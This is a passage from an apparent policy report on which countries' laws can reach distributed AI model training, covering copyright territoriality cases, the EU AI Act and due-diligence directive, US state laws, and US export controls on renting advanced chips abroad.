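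David Weil, an economist who later ran the department's wage division, studied the policy in *Public Enforcement/Private Monitoring* (2005) and found substantially fewer minimum wage violations among contractors whose clients monitored them strictly. This is some evidence that pressure on a client can improve conditions at a company it doesn't own, though the study was not an experiment, and contractors that accept strict monitoring may be more law-abiding to begin with.

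AI developers are also in a hurry to release their products, so a regulator that could delay a release would have similar leverage. The comparison works best for labelling staff, whose wages an inspector can check in much the same way. It works less well for safety, because payroll records don't show whether a test network was properly sealed. Holding back a shipment of shirts is also easier than removing one contractor's data from a trained model.

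The EU has chosen a broader approach. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and to prevent or end it. The EU narrowed the directive considerably in early 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the changes entered into force on 18 March. The directive now covers:

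- EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover (the limits used to be 1,000 employees and €450 million);
- non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU, however many people they employ;
- some franchising and licensing businesses, under separate limits.

Member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rules on compensation. As Arthur Cox explains, each member state's own law will decide whether victims can sue, so workers with the same complaint might be able to sue in one country but not in another.

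Meta and Google are large enough for the directive to cover them. A contractor the size of Irregular, which was worth $450 million in 2025 according to ComplexDiscovery, is almost certainly too small, but its large clients could still have to examine its work. The directive would fit a complaint like the Kenyan moderators' fairly well, because it deals with how suppliers treat their workers. It fits the other two cases badly. The exposure of personal data at Mercor might count as a privacy violation, but the loss of a client's training methods would not, and the directive wasn't written to make testers keep a network sealed.

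According to the summary published by the European Parliament, when several possible harms are equally likely and equally severe, a covered company can first assess those involving its direct business partners. In that case, a developer could start with its labelling company and leave the subcontractors until later.

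## Which country's law reaches the training

A supply-chain law or a definition of "developer" affects a company only if it applies to what that company does. A government needs a reason to claim authority over work done abroad. Usually the reason is that an act happened on its territory, that the product is sold or has effects there, or that the company is based there or has owners there. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The reason a government relies on determines what a regulator has to prove and what a company can escape by moving.

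### The place of training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports that Getty accused Stability AI of taking 12 million pictures from its website without permission.

Stability is a British company, but this helped Getty little because UK copyright law forbids unauthorised copying only when it happens in the UK. Stability accepted that it had copied Getty's pictures during training and said it had done so on Amazon's computers in the United States.

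Getty suspected that some of the work had taken place in the UK, because some of Stability's staff and contractors were there. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Getty struggled to piece together what had happened where, because the training was complicated and Stability had kept limited records. Getty also failed to follow up new leads in Stability's documents properly, so it couldn't ask the judge to hold the gaps against Stability. Getty dropped the claim after Stability's witnesses said at the trial in June 2025 that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the UK, and that nobody would have needed or wanted to download the training data to British machines.

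The English court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful in the UK. The law firm Sidley sums up the territorial rule as "no UK act, no UK infringement". Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where most of the training took place.

To win on this ground, a claimant needs records of which machine copied which file, and where the machine was. The developer and its cloud provider have those records, but the claimant usually doesn't. Splitting the training makes the claim harder to prove. In DiLoCo and similar methods, each site trains on its own portion of the data, so a photographer who sued in country C might have to show that her pictures were in the portion sent there. Avoiding the rule is easier, because a developer that rents its chips can choose a data centre in another country before the run begins.

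A legislature could require developers to record where they train, or presume that a local company trained locally unless it proves otherwise. Either rule would have helped Getty find out where the training happened, but British law still would not have covered training done in the United States.

### An Indian court looks further back

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on the agency's reports. According to Mishra (2025), in *Indian Copyright Act won't apply in dispute with ANI*, OpenAI's lawyer told the Delhi High Court in its defence that Getty had abandoned a similar claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. This was a weak precedent because the English court had not ruled on the point.

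The Delhi court gave its interim decision on 24 July 2026. Mondaq's *Copyright Puts AI On Trial* explains that the court separated the question of whether it could hear the case from whether India's Copyright Act applied to training on American servers. It could hear the case because ANI's main office is in Delhi and OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to users there. The judge provisionally thought the Act applied too, because storing the articles in the United States was only the "terminal step" in a chain that began with access to them from India.

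Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* reports that the judge's main worry was that OpenAI's argument would let infringers escape Indian law by moving the last step abroad. But he refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's work. He found that the training was probably "fair dealing", an exception to copyright, and that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles.

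Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed its appeal on 21 November and that the court set a hearing for 5 December. OpenAI argues that the training happens entirely outside India and that merely accessing material doesn't infringe copyright.

The judge's approach would make moving training abroad much less useful, but it could reach too far. Developers collect web pages from almost every country, so if access to a local website is enough, almost every country could apply its own copyright law to the same training run, and the developer would have to satisfy the strictest law. A court could limit this by also requiring a local copyright owner and local users. ANI's case had both.

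### When the weights cross a border

After Getty dropped its claim about training, it still had an argument about the finished model. UK law also prohibits importing an "infringing copy" if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) quotes the definition Getty relied on, which covers an imported article whose "making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". For example, the law applies to someone who knowingly ships pirated DVDs to London, even if the DVDs were pressed abroad.

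Getty said the same applied to Stable Diffusion. It argued that if Stability had trained the model in the UK, copying the pictures would have infringed copyright, so the model was an infringing copy when it arrived there.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in the High Court of England and Wales on 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). She agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible and that downloading a model into the UK counts as importing it. But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, so it was not enough that Stability had copied the pictures while making the model. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training and do not store the pictures.

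Carpmaels & Ransford think the judge may have been wrong. The definition says such an article is "also" an infringing copy, which suggests an alternative to the ordinary meaning, and it refers to how the article was made. Copying the pictures was a necessary part of making the model. Mondaq finds some merit in the judge's view despite the wording, because Getty's reading could cover any article made with the help of an infringing work at any stage. That would be a large change to the law, with effects well beyond AI.

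Getty got permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn. The judge who granted permission said the point under appeal has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that Getty would argue its case before the Court of Appeal the week it was published. Mondaq had expected a decision in spring or summer 2027.

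Even a win for Getty might have little effect, because a developer could stop offering downloads and still serve British customers through the cloud. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the weights enter the UK only when a user downloads the model. People who use the cloud version send prompts to servers abroad and get pictures back.

Getty didn't argue that the weights contained its pictures. A week after the English judgment, a Munich court accepted that kind of argument in a case about song lyrics. According to Carpmaels & Ransford, the court found that OpenAI's models had memorised training material and could reproduce it. If weights contain copies, a copy exists wherever the weights are, and the place of training matters less. The claimant would have to show that the model memorised the particular work. That is much easier to test than where a training run took place three years ago,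 but only if the model reproduces the work when prompted.

### The EU's claim over what companies sell there

The EU's AI Act avoids most of these difficulties by regulating access to the EU market. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever they are based. The Commission has to show that the model was supplied in the EU, but it doesn't have to show where the chips used to train it were located.

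A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps them for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

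A company can't avoid these duties by moving its training elsewhere, but it can by leaving the EU market, for example by blocking European users or keeping the model for its own research. Article 2 also covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the company running the system is elsewhere. But that rule applies to systems, and doesn't by itself give the maker of the underlying model the duties of a model provider.

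The Act's reach is less certain on copyright. Article 53 requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright owners to opt out of data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that this requirement applies to any provider on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated purpose is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker copyright rules.

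Lawyers disagree about whether the recital can have this effect. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that recitals aren't binding and can't justify an interpretation that contradicts a law's articles. EU copyright law, like the UK's, is territorial, so it doesn't normally apply when a company copies European photographs in Texas, and there may be nothing for the company's policy to comply with. On this view, the recital would extend the law to foreign copying, which the legislators could have done in an article but didn't.

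The reply is that the recital explains Article 53 without contradicting it, because the article doesn't limit the policy to training in the EU. The recital makes respect for European opt-outs a condition of selling in Europe, but it doesn't make the copying in Texas illegal. Similarly, a toy sold in Europe has to meet European safety standards even if the factory is in Vietnam.

The second view seems stronger when the Commission is asking a provider for a copyright policy. It is much weaker when a photographer sues for damages, because she has to show that someone infringed her copyright, and not having a policy is a separate offence. If the AI Act had applied in the UK, it would have given the regulator grounds to act in Getty's case, but it wouldn't have given Getty the training claim it had to drop. Only the Court of Justice can settle how much the recital adds.

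### What a US state can reach

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it trains and doesn't mention where the training happens. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A court would probably look for some connection with the state under either law, because the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another.

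The limit on a state's power to regulate conduct elsewhere is looser than it used to look. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California should be able to set conditions for models that companies offer to Californians, wherever the training took place. It would have more trouble regulating a company that trained and used a model only in Texas and had no business in California. A state also can't favour its own companies over outsiders, and its courts need a sufficient connection with a company before they can hear a case against it.

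Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a legislative proposal to replace conflicting state rules with a national framework.

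An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so companies have to follow SB 53 and its counterparts unless Congress pre-empts them or a court strikes them down. If Congress replaced the state laws with one national rule, that rule would be harder to escape by moving from California to Texas. If Congress pre-empted them without a replacement, no frontier-model law in the United States would cover the commissioned run in the invented example.

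### The company's home

A government can also regulate a company based in its country, wherever the company does its work. Registration papers and the head office address are usually enough to show where a company is based, so this is easier to prove than where the training took place. Ownership can be harder to prove, since a company may have several layers of shareholders in different countries.

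A company can try to avoid a country's rules by moving its registration or head office, or by paying a foreign contractor to do the regulated part. Lawmakers often respond by applying the rules based on where the ultimate parent company is located. That covers a foreign subsidiary but not an independent contractor, and it stops working if the owners sell the business or move the parent too.

A home country can pursue a company that has left, as China did with Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its founders built the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it was buying Manus. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and investment abroad.

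On paper, this was an American company buying a Singaporean one. China could still claim an interest in technology developed there before the company moved, and in how that technology had left the country. The case combined different grounds for jurisdiction, because the company was now based in Singapore but some of the earlier acts had happened in China. Moving a head office doesn't change where earlier work was done, and any founders, staff or assets that remain in the old country give its government a practical way to apply pressure.

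The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a contractor that trained a model entirely on rented machines abroad. Its home government would need a rule covering the company's conduct overseas, or evidence that staff at home had sent important technology or data out of the country.

### Technology inside the chips

Export controls normally apply when goods leave a country, but most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can require a licence even for a chip that has never been on American soil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the agency claims authority over certain foreign products made with American technology, software or tools.

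Suppose a factory in one Asian country makes a chip and sells it to a data centre in another. The seller has to consider three things:

- whether the chip is of a type that the rule covers;
- whether the manufacturer used the specified American technology, software or tools;
- whether the destination, buyer or intended use is one that the rule covers.

If the answer to all three is yes, the sale needs an American licence unless an exception applies, although neither company is American.

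The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced two such rules for advanced computing chips and supercomputers in October 2022, both aimed at China. BIS (2023) then extended the chip rule to a wider group of countries that the United States considers a security concern. Buyers in most of these countries can expect to get a licence, unless they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore gains little by ordering the chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. In December 2024, BIS extended the approach to some foreign chipmaking machines, including those with essential components that nobody could produce without American technology.

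The evidence needed is a chip's manufacturing history, which a data centre owner can't work out by looking at the chip. BIS provides a model certificate for suppliers to pass along and a list of warning signs for sellers. One company complained that the 2022 rules were too complex for all but a small group of specialists to fully understand, and another said they affected tens of millions of items. BIS disagreed about the complexity but simplified some of the tests.

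Moving the chip or the buyer does not reliably avoid the rule, because the technology's origin stays the same. The way to avoid it is to make good chips without American technology. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by the controls. BIS said it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage. As more countries succeed in building their own chip industries, the technology's origin becomes a weaker basis for applying American law.

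The rule also controls who receives the chips, not what a lawful owner does with them. A licensed data centre could train any model without further approval from BIS under this rule, although BIS addressed renting the chips to foreign customers in its separate remote-access rule. In January 2025 the agency issued a rule that would have applied similar reasoning to the weights of some advanced models trained abroad, but in May it announced that it wouldn't enforce that rule.

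### The four grounds applied to one run

Suppose that all four countries in the invented example are outside the EU and the United States, that the firm in country A sells the model in the EU, and that the American rule covers the type of chip used.

| Ground | Who can claim authority | Evidence needed | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the act happens | C and D; possibly B, if staff there ran the training | Records from the clouds and the contractor | Training in a country without such a law |
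| Where the product is sold or has effects | The EU | An offer or supply of the model there | Staying out of the EU market |
| Where the company is based or owned | A over the firm; B over the contractor | Company registers and ownership records | Moving the company, or using an independent contractor |
| Where the chips' technology comes from | The United States, over the supply of chips | Manufacturing history, destination and buyer | Using chips made without American technology |

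Up to six authorities could have a claim, but a claim is useful only if the authority has a law to apply. If countries A to D have no rules on AI training, only the EU and the United States remain, and the American claim extends no further than the chips. That would leave the EU to regulate the model. If the firm used the model only at home in country A, no authority would regulate it.

### Making a foreign company obey

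A country can apply its law to people abroad much more easily than it can make them obey. International courts have treated these as separate powers since the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey was entitled to apply its criminal law, but that a state can't exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because the steamer had continued to Constantinople and he had come ashore.

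Since August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers to demand documents, test a model, and ask the provider to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not entitle its staff to enter a data centre in country C.

If a provider has offices or bank accounts in the EU, national courts there can collect the fine. If it doesn't, the Commission would need help from a foreign court, and courts in the United States and many other countries generally refuse to collect another government's fines. The Dutch data protection authority has had this problem with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, which it fined €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was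 unenforceable.

The Commission has an advantage over the Dutch authority because a provider under the AI Act has, by definition, put a model on the European market, and often has customers there it doesn't want to lose. For the firm in country A, losing European sales could cost far more than the fine. The threat of losing sales is weak against a company that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe. Withdrawing a downloadable model also doesn't remove the copies people already have.

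An authorised representative helps the Commission get documents and answers, but the fines fall on the provider, so the representative doesn't give the Commission any assets to seize. The requirement to appoint one works best with companies that already intend to cooperate, because a company that intends to ignore the Act may not appoint one.

### Orders that conflict

A company subject to the laws of several countries may receive conflicting orders. Suppose the Commission asks the firm in country A for the records of its training run, which the contractor has stored in country C, and the law in C forbids anyone to give such records to a foreign authority without permission. China's Data Security Law has such a ban for data stored in China, and the EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws.

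Usually no court sits above both authorities to decide which order the company must follow. In a 1987 case involving the French company Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosure didn't prevent American courts from ordering a company to produce evidence, though the courts should take the French interest into account. A French prosecutor wouldn't have to accept that result. The company can ask for permission in one country or more time in the other, but if both refuse, it has to choose which law to break. It will probably break the one with the smaller penalty, or the one whose government can reach less of the company.

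Orders about the weights could also conflict. A court in country B might order the contractor to preserve the model as evidence in a lawsuit, while a regulator in country D orders it to delete the model as dangerous. With DiLoCo, each site has a full copy of the weights, so the contractor could delete the copy in D and keep the one in C. That would satisfy both orders if the regulator's order covered only the copy in its own territory. If it covered every copy, the contractor would have to disobey either the court or the regulator, and the regulator would need country C's help to get the last copy deleted.

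## Renting restricted chips in third countries

Until November 2026, US export law seemed to let Chinese companies go to third countries to rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS then issued a rule to stop this. The rule deals with computing split across sites, companies and countries much more directly than EU or California law does, but its purpose is to keep computing power from China and certain other countries, not to make models safe.

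### Why renting looked lawful

Export rules apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS published an advisory opinion in January 2009 that these rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this view in 2014. The agency's reason, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends data and receives results, while the chip stays where it is.

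These opinions became much more important in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies soon found other ways to use the chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

A year later, a second rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a licence to send advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. This plainly covered a Chinese company buying chips for its own data centre in Singapore. It didn't expressly cover a Singaporean company that bought chips and rented them to Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026).

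Not all the chips that South-East Asian countries imported in these years stayed there to be rented out. According to National Law Review, smugglers probably took some of them on to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import the chips.

The Biden administration had tried a much broader solution in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing to the whole world, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled some models' weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and issued a replacement 18 months later.

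### INF Tech and Megaspeed

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Aivres, an American supplier, had sold the 32 server racks containing the chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. On the usual reading of the rules at the time, nobody in this chain needed a licence. The buyer was Indonesian, Indonesia wasn't a restricted destination, and INF Tech received computing power instead of chips.

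The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, is less clear. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating the company, while Nvidia said it had found no sign that anyone had diverted the chips. A year later The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that the US government had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names companies that need special licences. None of this amounts to a finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

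An investigator would have to distinguish between three possibilities. If someone moved the chips into China without a licence, that was illegal all along. If a Chinese company secretly controlled Megaspeed, the purchases themselves would have needed a licence. But if Megaspeed was really Singaporean and its Chinese customers used chips that never left South-East Asia, it was doing the same kind of business as Indosat.

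### How much computing is too much

The new rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until 19 January. Its main provision covers sales of advanced chips, and servers containing them, to data centres outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

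TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that gives more credit for calculations on longer numbers:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. It is 11,984,824 for 757 H100s and 12,000,656 for 758.

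National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

If INF Tech's 32 racks were of the kind in the last row, their aggregate TPP would be about 83 million, almost seven times the threshold.

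The threshold is low by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy roughly 1,700 H100s (26,900,000 TPP) a year without a licence. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s and their servers need only about 1 megawatt before cooling.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3×10^17 operations a second. They would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. The limit therefore applies long before a customer has enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time. A cloud company can also apply a speed limit much more easily than a limit on total training compute, because it only needs to know which chips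 it has rented to whom.

### Splitting by site

Suppose a cloud company has data centres in Norway and Portugal, and a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each. Its access at each site is 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, just over half the threshold. But the rule adds together access at "linked data centers", so if the sites are linked, the total is 12,665,600 TPP, which exceeds the threshold. A supplier that knows this needs a licence to send additional advanced chips to either site.

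Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites are linked if networks connect them, physically or digitally, so that they work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that such sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If the Norwegian and Portuguese sites did none of this, each would be below the threshold. Their combined total would also be below it, at 11,082,400 TPP, if the Chinese company rented only 300 chips in Portugal, however many chips other customers used there.

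This definition is a clear improvement on President Biden's 2023 order, which would have counted a cluster only if it was in a single data centre. It works less well when the sites have different owners. If the Chinese company rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated clouds, it can connect them itself with a method such as DiLoCo. The clouds aren't sharing resources or replicating data for each other, so it is doubtful that their data centres count as linked. BIS could reply that the definition includes digital links and that a shared training run is one. Even then, the licence requirement depends on knowledge, and neither cloud would necessarily know about the other.

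### Splitting by company

A customer can also have another company sign the contract. Suppose the firm in country A in the invented example has a Chinese parent, while the contractor in country B and the two clouds have no connection with China. The contractor rents 20,000 chips in country D. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, their combined TPP is 320 million, nearly 27 times the threshold, but the cloud's customer is the contractor and not the firm with the Chinese parent.

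The rule covers access "to or for" a restricted-country company. Holland & Knight report that BIS applies this to a customer that trains models for such a company, takes part in their training, or provides models to it. So a supplier that has reason to know who commissioned the run needs a licence to send chips to the cloud in country D. State laws on frontier models are unclear about whether the client who orders a training run is responsible for it, but under this rule the client's identity determines whether the supplier needs a licence.

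The wording about providing models is much broader. A Brazilian company might train a model for its own use on rented chips and later sell a Chinese retailer access to it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the rule as covering models that companies supply to restricted customers, so the sale could affect the cloud's future chip deliveries. The outcome is less clear if the Brazilian company publishes the weights and the retailer downloads them. The public comments would be a good place to raise this, because a cloud can't sensibly monitor everyone who might download its customers' models.

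To show that it doesn't know of a prohibited use, a supplier must collect information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A start-up can move its headquarters abroad, as Manus did, while its owners stay where they are.

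A company can have its headquarters in one country and owners in another. A Shanghai investor's small stake in a Korean company doesn't make it a restricted-country company, but a supplier would still want to know about the stake. Holland & Knight think the rule's wording may require suppliers to consider control as well as ownership when identifying a company's ultimate parent. That reading would also cover a company that a Chinese firm controls by contract or through voting rights.

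If the data centre's operator can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping the chips. "Knowledge" already includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. The presumption means that the operator has to answer if it wants more chips. Otherwise, a supplier would be safer asking no questions, and its customers would have good reason to keep poor records.

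BIS has a separate rule on affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule until 9 November 2026, unless the agency extended the suspension. The remote-access rule doesn't depend on the affiliates rule, because a company can be a restricted-country company without being listed or having a listed parent.

### Splitting by country

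The data-centre control applies in every foreign country, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting chips in Portugal instead of Malaysia. BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because it thinks people there are especially likely to divert chips to China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

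Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the country licence if their suppliers report each month what they sent, how many units, to whom and where. They aren't exempt from the data-centre control. An American cloud company could therefore import 5,000 H100s into Malaysia without a country licence, but would still need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company.

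Most law firms list only those five countries. Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates, where a new licence requirement applies unless the transaction involves only certain companies that the US government has already approved. Other firms may have left out the UAE partly because they were summarising newly added countries, and BIS had already required licences for advanced chips there since 2023. A company planning a data centre in Abu Dhabi should still assume it needs to deal with the provision.

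When BIS decides on licences for the five countries, it will consider how well each controls its own exports and how closely each cooperates with American enforcement. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, among other measures. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If the figures are accurate, they could show that a data centre has bought far more chips than its electricity supply could run, which would suggest that some of the chips are elsewhere.

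The rule also tightens control over factories that make chips for other companies. Otherwise, a Chinese company could respond to the rental limits by designing its own chips and ordering them from a foreign factory. Factories now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight point out that designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorised and so need specific approval, even though the rule isn't aimed at Israel.

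### Chips already in place

A data centre operator could buy 2,000 H100s for local universities and decide two years later to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Although the chips stay in place, BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", its term for a change in the user or use of a controlled item within a foreign country. The operator needs a licence before making the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn their customers about this requirement.

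Data centres that were already renting out "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale note that BIS doesn't define "significant" here, though it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS also doesn't identify the ban that this licence would exempt a data centre from. The stated consequence of not getting a licence is that the data centre could "face future export restrictions".

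American officials can carry out that threat without entering a building in Malaysia. A data centre that can't buy new chips will fall behind its competitors within a few years, and most large data centres plan to expand. The threat is weaker against a small operator that has all the chips it wants and intends to run them until they wear out.

One exception lets data centres rent computing power to restricted-country companies without a licence if they provide it only for a "commercial recommender system" and the arrangement is reported to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The exception could help a company such as ByteDance, whose TikTok app chooses which videos to show people. But the same chips can train a chatbot, so a cloud provider relying on the exception would have to trust the customer's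 word or negotiate a way to check it.

### Chips inside the United States

The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. According to National Law Review, a chip that an American factory or importer delivers to a data centre in Texas has not been exported, so the rule doesn't cover renting it out. A Chinese company whose Malaysian supplier needs a licence for 758 H100s could rent 10,000 in Texas without triggering this rule.

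This makes little sense if BIS is concerned only with what the company could do with the computing power, because a model trained in Texas is just as capable as one trained in Malaysia. It makes more sense if BIS also worries about supervision. American authorities can serve orders on the operator in Texas, demand its records and seize its equipment. The equipment would also have to cross the US border to reach China. But these powers let the authorities investigate later, rather than review the rental beforehand as a licence would, and BIS wouldn't necessarily know that there was anything to investigate.

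According to National Law Review, the November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced models. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Texas and download its weights without needing a licence under that control.

### Whether BIS has the power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority to control exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power is a service, and according to WilmerHale, the rule appears to expand BIS's authority to cover it. The firm considers it unclear whether the Act allows all of that expansion.

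Opponents of the rule can ask why BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act if it already had the power the bill would grant. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. The Senate has a version with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but has not passed it. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

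The best answer is that most of the rule still regulates hardware. Shipping servers to Malaysia is an export, and BIS has always been able to attach conditions to an export based on what the buyer will do with it. For example, a supplier needs a licence to sell certain chemicals to someone who plans to make weapons with them, even though BIS has no general authority over chemistry. On this view, the new rule makes renting a server to certain customers a forbidden use.

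This seems a good defence of the licence requirement at the time of sale. The defence is weaker when BIS applies the rule to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, because the supposed transfer may involve no change of owner or location. The 90-day licence is even harder to defend, since it applies to rentals that began before the rule took effect and it isn't clear what prohibition it lifts.

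A court may not decide the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the procedures that companies normally use to challenge a federal rule, so the best opportunity for a ruling may come only when BIS tries to penalise someone. Few suppliers will want to be the test case, since they need licences from BIS for the rest of their business.

The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the dispute and could also deal with the data centres in Texas. The Institute for Security and Technology describes it as covering some foreign access to computing hosted in the United States. But the bill would only give BIS the authority, and the agency would still have to write a rule for American data centres.

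### Whether renting was ever lawful

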